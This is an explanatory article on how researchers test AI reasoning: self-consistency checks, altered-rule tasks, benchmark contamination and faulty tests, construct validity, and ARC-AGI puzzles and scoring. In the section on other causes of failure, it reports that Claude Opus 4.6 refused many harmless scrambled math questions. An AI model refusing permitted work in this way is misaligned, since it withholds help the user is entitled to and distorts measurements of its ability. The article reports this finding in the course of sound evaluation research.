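A model that misapplies a concept might have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like a child who always borrows when subtracting, or it might have no stable idea at all. To distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models produce five true and five false examples of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate conversation, they asked each model whether its own example was an instance of the concept. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time, or 0.22 on the doubled scale. The rate was below 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 32% for GPT-4o. This test can prove that something is wrong but can't prove that a model is right, because a model with a consistent misconception would also agree with its own answers.

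The researchers then extended the method to questions without an answer key. They took questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and kept those the model answered correctly. For each one, the model wrote and answered five new questions about the same concept, then marked its answers in a fresh conversation. It also wrote a subtly wrong version of each answer and marked that, so a model that approved everything would not get a perfect score.

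In one case, Claude correctly defined second cousins as people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents. It then wrote a question asking how two people are related if the grandfather of one's father was the brother of the grandfather of the other's mother. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked that answer wrong. Such a disagreement means that the model made a mistake in either answering or marking. If it makes the same mistake in both, the test misses it, which is why Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound.

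The models' marks were wrong in this sense 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The published figure is 0.62, again because of the doubling. This figure is a lower bound on mistakes of some kind, but some of them may not be misunderstandings. A badly worded question counts against the model, and so does missing a small error that the model itself planted, which partly tests proofreading. That may be why o3-mini, the most consistent model in the first exercise, still went wrong 33% of the time in the second.

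### Newer models

The closest thing to a replication on models from 2026 uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) instead of poems and games. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to write the rule as a computer program. A program is a much stricter definition than an English sentence, because a computer can run it on hundreds of grids. In separate conversations, the models had to classify examples, invent one, repair a faulty one and work backwards from an output to an input.

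The gap between stating a rule and using it remained. Where a model's program passed all of a puzzle's original examples, the model still got some of the other tasks wrong:

| Task | 400 public puzzles | 50 new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 7% wrong | 19% wrong |
| Invent an example | 16% wrong | 40% wrong |
| Work backwards | 10% wrong | 30% wrong |

In about four fifths of these errors, the model's answer contradicted its own program. The figures for the new puzzles are rough, because the models wrote few correct programs for them. On those puzzles, the models were especially bad at rejecting people's mistakes and accepted 47% to 71% of them. But some of these mistakes could be reasonable answers, because a puzzle's few examples can fit more than one rule.

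The material is too different for these percentages to show whether models have improved since 2025. The percentages may also partly reflect mistakes in applying a rule the model knows. A computer runs the program without error, but the model has to apply the rule to a grid itself, and a human programmer would sometimes slip too. Most of the models also ran at low effort settings. When Beger and colleagues removed Claude's allowance for thinking before it answered, the share of public puzzles on which it passed all five tasks fell from 38% to 22%. Still, testing different uses of a rule exposed more failures than repeating one use. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed completely, one further attempt at each of the five tasks exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for five attempts at a single task.

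*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (July 2026) reports a similar problem in a smaller experiment. Models had to work out the laws of an altered physical world, restate them in a usable form and make predictions. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 6 of 15 trials between them. In both of its failures, Claude stated a rule correctly at first, then dropped or distorted it in the restatement.

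The strongest recent models seem to make fewer conceptual mistakes in established subjects. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), an October study that included GPT-6.1, sorted models' mistakes on questions about quantum field theory. Conceptual errors were the main problem for weaker models but uncommon among stronger ones. The stronger models still miscalculated, answered a slightly different question, or gave a familiar textbook result instead of the one the question called for. Recalling textbook results in this way would produce correct answers on an exam made of familiar questions.

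### Leaked questions

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. It can easily happen by accident, because many tests are public and much of the training data is public text. It can also happen indirectly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out that when developers spend years improving their scores on the same benchmark (a standard set of test questions), they end up choosing methods that suit that benchmark. This affects scores much as leaked questions would.

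Testers can look for leaks by asking the model to recite a question or its official answer from a small hint, or by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops. Test designers can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into their files. Developers can then filter any document that contains it out of the training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the files. None of these checks can prove that a test hasn't leaked, because a model may have learned from a document it can't recite, and people who copy the questions elsewhere may leave out the string. A lower score on the new questions doesn't prove a leak either, since those questions may be harder.

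OpenAI used the first approach when it audited SWE-bench Verified, which had been one of the most widely used tests of programming ability. The benchmark consists of 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. Each problem is based on a reported fault or requested change that a programmer had already dealt with. The model receives the report or request and the old code, writes its own solution, and passes if the code satisfies a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

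The first warning came when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had added this setting around version 4.1 or 4.2. Nobody could reliably solve such a problem from its description alone, so the model's success is good evidence that the answer came from somewhere else.

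OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the official solutions and up to 15 turns to draw out details. Separate models judged how much the three had revealed and whether GPT-5 had given too much away. All three recalled at least some problems in detail. When given one problem's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact change and line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix that checked for both a missing username and a missing password, although the hint had mentioned only the username.

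A model might occasionally guess a short fix, but it couldn't plausibly guess someone else's comment word for word, so these examples establish that the models had seen some of the material. They don't show how many points this added to each model's score. OpenAI gives no estimate either, although it says it found evidence that models do better on problems they saw in training.

### Tests that reject correct answers

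The audit also found many false fails. OpenAI looked at 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Nobody audited the other 362, so the total number of faulty problems may be higher.

In 49 of the 138 problems, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 26 problems, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. For example, one description mentioned a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

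These faults and the leaks push scores in opposite directions, but they also interact. A model that has memorized the official solution can give a function the required name, `get_annotation`, while a model that programs equally well but hasn't memorized the solution fails. When the top scores rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, OpenAI could not tell how much of the rise came from better programming. In April 2026, a co-creator of the benchmark wrote in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the top score had reached 93.9%. That leaves about 30 failures, so the leading model must have passed at least 50 of the 82 problems the engineers had found faulty. Some of those problems may have been easier than the engineers thought, but memorized solutions would also explain the result.

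OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after auditing the 731 public problems. Models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, judged 200 of the problems broken, and a separate review by software engineers judged 249 broken. Some had overly strict tests, like those in the earlier benchmark. Others had tests so thin that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named thin tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

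### Construct validity

A programming test with no leaked questions and no marking errors may still be a poor measure of whether a model can do a programmer's job. Psychologists would say that such a test lacks construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. They developed the idea for things like personality, which nobody can measure directly, and AI researchers face the same difficulty with "reasoning".

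Bean and colleagues reviewed how well AI benchmarks deal with it. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and ended up with 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts assessed them. Among their findings:

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were testing | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence that the test measured it | 53.4% |
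| Reused questions from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Used statistics to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The reviewers classed 47.8% of the definitions that did exist as disputed, including those of qualities such as "harmlessness". About half of the benchmarks came with no argument that a high score meant what their titles suggested. These percentages involve a fair amount of judgement, since reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately well. They also exclude benchmarks that AI companies released without publishing them at a conference, and any from 2025 onwards. But the problems are common enough that reviewers with somewhat different judgement would still find them.

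One example in Bean and colleagues' review is GSM8K, a popular collection of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, though models do noticeably worse on newly written problems of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Presenting the score as a measure of general logical reasoning is a problem because the questions also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a single score can't show which of these skills a model lacks.

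An exam written for people can also miss an AI system's weaknesses. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. This makes sense for students, because the competition is meant to test their mathematical ideas. But language models have often struggled with arithmetic on large numbers, and a perfect score on the AIME wouldn't reveal that weakness.

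## How do you design a test that memory and shortcuts cannot pass?

A question can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut leads to a wrong answer. Pfungst tested Clever Hans with such questions by making sure that nobody present knew the answer. Designers of AI tests can do the same by naming a rival explanation for the system's success, then looking for questions on which that explanation and the real ability would produce different answers.

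With language models, the usual rival explanation for good test performance is memory. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls behaviour robust if it would survive small changes in the surrounding conditions, including changes the system never meets. A lookup table's behaviour isn't robust in this sense.

### From a rival to a verdict

Suppose a model can add any two numbers up to 99. It may have memorised the answers, since there are only 10,000 such sums and many appear all over the web. To find out, a designer can ask for sums in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column counts nines instead of tens. "27" then means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25, and "35" means 3 × 9 + 5 = 32. The total is 57, or 6 × 9 + 3, which is written "63". A model that recites the familiar base-10 sum will answer "62".

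The designer has to choose sums whose answers in base 9 differ from those in ordinary arithmetic. The sum 23 + 34 is 57 in both, so it can't separate the two explanations, and about a quarter of two-digit sums have the same defect. A model might also give familiar answers because it ignored the instruction about base 9, so the designer needs a simpler question as a check, such as which number comes after 18.

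| Question in base 9 | Can add in base 9 | Understands base 9 but recites sums | Ignores the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 34 | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| 27 + 35 | 63 | 62 | 62 |
| Number after 18 | 20 | 20 | 19 |

A model that answers 62 and 20 has understood the instruction but falls back on base-10 addition. One that answers 63 isn't relying on memorised base-10 sums, although it could also have memorised some base-9 sums.

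Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment in *Reasoning or Reciting?* with 1,000 sums in each base. Reasoning step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2% right in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9, even though it answered 90% of the what-comes-next questions correctly. Familiarity explains the scores better than difficulty does, because GPT-4 got 60.2% right in base 8, which is fairly common in computing. Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 may be a little harder than base 10 because its sums have more digits on average, but base 8 should then be harder still.

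However, GPT-4 got 88.4% of the base-9 sums right after seeing 16 worked examples, so it was not merely reciting. Wu and colleagues conclude that the same model can both reason and recite, in proportions that vary by task.

### Familiar problems with something changed

Base-9 arithmetic was one of eleven tasks that changed a rule but kept the method. In the chess task, the knights and bishops swapped starting positions, and GPT-4 had to judge whether the moves of an opening were legal. Its accuracy fell from 87.8% with the standard setup to 53.6% with the swap, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although it correctly answered every question about where the swapped pieces started.

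*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) makes a gentler change. It turns 100 word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 ways gives 5,000 questions that need the same steps as the originals. A further version adds a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

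| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically, but the drops in the middle column are weak evidence for that. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the 25 models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, so some models may have made more arithmetic mistakes. Allowing for this left only four of the eight changes significant.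 A drop that isn't significant may still be real, but with only 100 original questions, a three-point drop represents just three questions.

The irrelevant remarks caused drops far too large to be due to chance, and Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine them, but these drops have a different weakness as evidence. People usually assume that a question mentions something for a reason, and schoolchildren learn that every number in a word problem is there to be used, so some of them would probably subtract the small kiwis too. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the models with an imagined pupil who understands mathematics, but they didn't test any pupils.

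### How newer models cope

These early results are now mostly of historical interest. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) still found that every model it tried did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. By August 2026, the stronger models were much less affected when *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Distracting context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024.

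*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the text of AIME competition problems without changing the mathematics. For example, it reversed the letters of every word, wrote the text in a zigzag across a grid, or alternated the words of two different problems. The models were also given the rule for unscrambling the text. Accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell more for models with openly available weights, with average drops of up to 54%.

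Models still do worse when the rules change than when only the wording changes. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) altered arithmetic in nine ways, such as making "+" mean multiplication or reversing the digits of every number. GPT-5 got 83.7% right when the question stated the new rule, and 87.7% when it had to work out the rule from 512 examples. With neither the rule nor any examples, it scored 19.8%, because about a fifth of the questions have the same answer under both sets of rules. For example, 2 + 2 is still 4 when "+" and "×" are swapped.

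O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether models failed because they had to learn a new rule or because they had to override an old one. They replaced the operators with meaningless letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4. After 512 examples, the older model Qwen2.5 72B got 99.6% right with the letters, but only about 45% when "+" and "×" had swapped meanings. The rule was equally new in both cases, so the familiar meaning of the symbols must have caused most of the failures. The researchers did not report this comparison for GPT-5, so the cause of its remaining errors is less clear.

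As models improve, designers have to search harder for changes that cause failures. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026) rewrites standard computing problems to remove the cues that would let a model recognise them from a textbook. In one pair of problems, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. This is easy with two colours, but nobody knows a method that is always fast with three. The procedure checks that each rewrite is solvable and still has the same answer, then keeps the ones that the most models on a panel fail. This is a good way to find failures, but it reveals little about how common they are, because it discards rewrites that the models can handle.

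### Do the answers fit together?

A system's answers can also reveal whether it has learned the structure behind them. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) trained language models on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. A model trained on shortest routes produced a valid route to the requested destination 99% of the time. A passenger would reasonably conclude that it knew the street map.

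But a map implies more than a list of good routes. If two routes end at the same corner, the same turns must be legal next, but if they end at different corners, some continuation will normally be legal after only one of them. Testers can therefore check whether the model tells pairs of routes apart. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) requires the model to give the continuation a probability above 1% where it is legal and below 1% where it isn't. Vafa and colleagues' models often failed such comparisons, and a map reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that could not exist.

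The researchers tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, a change that a driver with a correct map could easily handle. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of successful rides fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. A model trained on random routes through the city still succeeded on 97% of rides when they replaced half of its turns. The first model was trained on shortest routes, which may have given it too little experience of being off course.

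Failing on detours doesn't prove that a model has the wrong map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) put a model through a harsh version of the test, which often forced it to take the legal turn it rated least likely. The model stopped at the destination in 63.6% of 10,000 rides and made an illegal move in 25.6%. The paper found that the forced turns did no special damage to the model's internal record of its position. That record was sometimes weak or noisy on ordinary rides too, and correcting it turned failed rides into successful ones. So a model with a correct map can still fail because it loses track of its position.

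Vafa and colleagues asked a similar question about planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a model to predict orbits, which it did very accurately. A model could manage this by learning the shapes of orbits, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did, without learning the force that produces them. According to Newton's law, that force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

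To separate these possibilities, the researchers trained the model a little further on a small number of forces and examined its predictions for the rest. A few examples fit many different laws, so a model's other predictions indicate which law it tends toward. The researchers then searched for a formula that matched the predictions, and found a nonsensical one instead of Newton's.

This is good evidence that the model predicted orbits accurately without learning Newton's law. It is weaker evidence about what the model learned instead, because the method compares a model with a structure the tester already has in mind. Both experiments also used models built for a single purpose, so testers would need to repeat them on a large general model before applying the results to it.

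### Raising the difficulty step by step

Memory and shortcuts can also fail as problems get longer. In one question from Mirzadeh and colleagues, models must calculate the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute drops after ten minutes. A longer version adds a third price, and the longest also adds a discount. Across the three levels, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 44.0% and then 41.8%, while o1-preview's stayed above 92%. Testing only at the first level would have missed most of the difference between them.

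In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) took this approach much further, using puzzles that they could enlarge one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers compared models that write out long reasoning before they answer with similar models that don't. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and neither kind solved any of the large ones. Shojaee and colleagues took this collapse as a sign of a fundamental limitation.

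A reply soon followed, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgements credit the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argues that the collapse had other causes. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because six or more pairs of people cannot get across under the rules in a boat that holds three, yet models scored zero for not solving them. Other puzzles had solutions too long for the models to write down. The Tower of Hanoi needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, which is 32,767 moves for 15 discs. At ten tokens a move, the list would take more than 300,000 tokens, beyond what these models could produce in one answer.

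The output limit can't excuse a failure on ten discs, since 1,023 moves would fit comfortably. But a long list is also easy to spoil. Suppose a model knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with slips that are independent and never corrected. Its chance of producing a perfect list is 0.999 to the power of the number of moves:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
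| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 1.7% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 6 in 10¹⁵ |

Such a model's scores would drop sharply even though its method never changed. Golikov and colleagues found direct evidence that length alone can reduce accuracy. They gave models several unrelated competition problems in one request and graded only the last. The open-weight models became less accurate on that problem as their working on the earlier ones grew longer, while the leading commercial models were less affected.

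The *Comment* recommends accepting other forms of answer, to separate understanding a method from carrying it out. For example, a model could write a short program that prints the Tower of Hanoi moves for any number of discs. But that program is a standard textbook exercise, so the model could write it from memory. In a better test, the rules would be changed enough that no textbook program works, and the model would have to write a new program, which would then be run on puzzles of many sizes.

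Both sides were partly right. The models of 2025 could not write out very long solutions without help, which would matter to anyone who needed such solutions. But a zero on an impossible puzzle is not evidence about the model, and a zero on a puzzle with a very long solution doesn't show that the model lacked the method.

### Problems that nobody has solved

The tests described so far use problems whose answers somebody already knows. An unsolved problem protects better against memory, because there is no published answer to recall. Testers still have to mark the result, so they look for problems whose solutions are much easier to check than to find. Mathematics has many of these, and a computer can verify a proof line by line if it is written for a checking program such as Lean.

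In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them over a sign error. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026).

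No table of known answers, however large, could have produced these results. The model may well have combined known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too, and choosing the right combination is a large part of the skill. Success on this scale is therefore strong evidence that the model can do new mathematics.

A test on open problems is much less useful for finding where the model fails. The model reportedly made progress on about 9% of the problems it was given. Its failures on the rest aren't evidence of a blind spot, because human experts had failed on them too, and some may be beyond any known method. A mistake in a school exercise would be more revealing. Open problems also don't cover mathematics evenly, because they are the questions that mathematicians found interesting and couldn't answer.

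An idea can also exist before anyone publishes it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours (Live Science, September 2026, *Why would you ruin your career?*). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It also says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model (KDnuggets, 2026, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*).

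The proof is correct whoever is right about its origin. But if the central idea came from Buckmaster, the agents showed that they could carry out a very difficult plan, which is a different ability from thinking of one. Nobody can tell from the proof where the idea came from. Shieber's condition that the machine must work without outside help applies here too. To show that a system met it, a tester needs a record of everything the system received before and during the attempt.

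### Ruling out other causes of failure

When a model does worse on an altered problem, people might too. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people could adapt to their changed rules given enough time, but they didn't test this. O'Brien and colleagues also had no human comparison, partly because it is hard to set a fair time limit for reading 512 examples. A useful baseline would give people the same instructions and tools as the model, enough time, and paper to work on if the model can write out its steps.

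A human baseline is most needed when a question has no single right answer. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests open-ended reasoning about imaginary changes to the world, and gives GPT-5.5 a score of 64.62 and Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 59.11. We can rank the two models by these scores, but to tell whether either reasons badly, we would want to know what well-informed people score under the same marking scheme. A baseline can also change the explanation for a failure. If most people also struggled to add in base 9, GPT-4's low score would be weaker evidence of recitation, but GPT-4 would still be bad at adding in base 9.

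Sometimes the marking is wrong. When O'Brien and colleagues showed GPT-5 only one example of a new rule, many of the answers marked wrong followed a different rule that fitted the example equally well. Counting those answers as correct raised its score by 59 points. With 16 or more examples, almost no ambiguity remained, so the correction made almost no difference.

A model may also score poorly because it refuses to answer. In Golikov and colleagues' experiment with scrambled text, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, far more than that of GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude refused to answer many of the scrambled questions, so its score is poor evidence of how well it could have solved them, or of whether its mathematics depended on familiar formatting. A tester can catch this by reading a sample of the failed answers and counting refusals separately from wrong answers.

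Finally, the test harness can break. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) originally reported that GPT-5.4, on a low effort setting, correctly answered only 7 of 11 questions about a rule with a chain of exceptions. A later version withdrew the claim. None of the saved programs could reproduce the result, and GPT-5.4 answered all 11 questions correctly when they were rerun on the same setting.

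## What have puzzles that are easy for people shown about AI?

An AI system's failure on a puzzle that an ordinary person solves in a minute is more informative than a failure on an unsolved problem. François Chollet has designed such puzzles since 2019, and some AI systems that did well on exams far harder for people have scored close to zero on them.

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains why skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a chess program, because developers can "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, by writing it in by hand or by training the program on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

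Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills over some range of tasks. The measure has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the practised ones. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled at tasks it didn't know about in advance. Chollet doesn't claim that this is the only correct definition, but he thinks researchers can build tests on it.

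In December 2024, François Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have arrived when "creating tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes impossible. ARC Prize is the non-profit foundation he started with Mike Knoop to run his ARC-AGI tests.

In most tests, a system shows that it has an ability by succeeding. Under Chollet's criterion, the evidence for general intelligence is that test-makers have tried hard to find a puzzle that is easy for people but that the system gets wrong, and have failed. One such puzzle shows that the system has a gap. If they find none, the evidence is only as strong as their search was thorough, and no finite search can prove that no such puzzle exists.

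### Grids and games

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is the collection of coloured-grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues used. In one puzzle, each input grid contains several small coloured shapes, and the output is the shape that appears most often. The solver has to work out from the examples that the puzzle is about counting. It must then choose the size of the output grid and the colour of every cell, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

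Chollet restricted the puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, which is a set of ideas people seem to be born with, such as the idea that objects persist or that small collections can be counted. He left out words, arrows and anything else people have to learn. He also wrote most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer might reverse-engineer a program that generated them.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

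ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal, so a new player has to discover them by trying things and watching what happens. In a public game called ls20, the player steers a small block around a walled map. Touching certain tiles changes a key displayed in the corner of the screen, and the level ends when the block enters a door whose pattern matches the key.

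The first level of each game is an easy tutorial. In the game ls20, pressing keys at random wins that level once in 355 attempts. The designers' general limit for random play was one win in 10,000 attempts, but they accept the higher rate for a tutorial.

### How easy is easy?

For ARC-AGI-1, Chollet checked only that at least one of three high-IQ people had solved each puzzle. ARC Prize tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 members of the public and kept the puzzles that at least two of them solved. The average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

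For ARC-AGI-3, ten people tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that every game passed this check. An average person would not finish them all. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

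That estimate is low partly because the scoring penalises wasted moves. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how many moves they made, and takes the middle person's count, h, as the human baseline. If the AI system takes a moves, its score for the level is

S = (h / a)²

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. A system that needs twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice, ARC Prize stops a system after five times the human count to save money. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. Here is how a system might do in such a game:

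| Level | Human baseline | System's moves | Level score | Added to game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 6.7 points |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 25% | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 9% | 2.4 points |
| 5 | 50 | stopped at 250 | 0% | 0 points |

The system finished four of the five levels but scored only 17.4%. It would have scored 67% if it had finished those four levels at the human pace. So a low score can come from a system that works out most of the game slowly, as well as from one that works out none of it.

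The formula discourages blind trial and error and comes closer to Chollet's definition than counting solved puzzles does. But it measures efficiency only in moves. It doesn't penalize a system for how long it computes between moves or for its years' worth of training data, although Chollet's definition requires adjusting for experience.

### Why some puzzles stay secret

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games and keeps 110 private. It uses 55 of those to test commercial models, whose developers could in principle record the games sent to their servers. It guards the other 55 more closely and uses them for its annual competition, in which entries run without internet access.

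To show why public games are unsuitable for official scores, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying moves recorded from people. The program is a lookup table, so anyone who took its perfect score as a sign of learning would be giving it a false pass.

Keeping the puzzles secret stops a system from memorising the answers, but the system can still practise on similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-2, solve them and check the solutions. The developer can then train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Repeating this millions of times could cover most of the ideas in the hidden puzzles. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

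The training data for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think almost certainly included ARC material. When ARC Prize gave the model grids of numbers without mentioning colours or the name of the test, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for them. This doesn't show how much practice the model had with ARC or how much its score depended on that practice.

If a system can solve new puzzles after practising on a million similar ones, its score correctly shows that ability, but is much weaker evidence that it learns efficiently. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should be able to practise for a good intelligence test in advance, so ARC Prize designed the private games in ARC-AGI-3 to share few mechanics with the public ones.

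### The scores so far

AI systems scored poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. In 2020, the best of 913 competing teams scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse until late 2024, when OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%. A version using 172 times as much computing power scored 87.5%, according to a statement by Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024).

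Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-2. The winning competition entry of 2025 scored 24.03%. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that Yi-Chia Chen had won that year's contest with 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score came from hidden puzzles. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 had already scored above 90% on both tests by July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

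| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | |
| 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | |
| 2024 | Best competition score | 53.5% | |
| December 2024 | o3 | 75.7% to 87.5% | |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | | 3.0% |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | | 24.03% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | above 90% | above 90% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner | | 91.25% |

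The competition entries had to run on modest hardware. The 2025 winner cost $0.20 a puzzle (ARC Prize, 2025). One of the top systems a year later used a freely available language model on four graphics processors (Frieder, 2026, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*). Several copies of the model write programs to solve a puzzle and test them, and the system then inspects the solutions and revises the answers in a separate step. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many small choices in design and training rather than any single idea.

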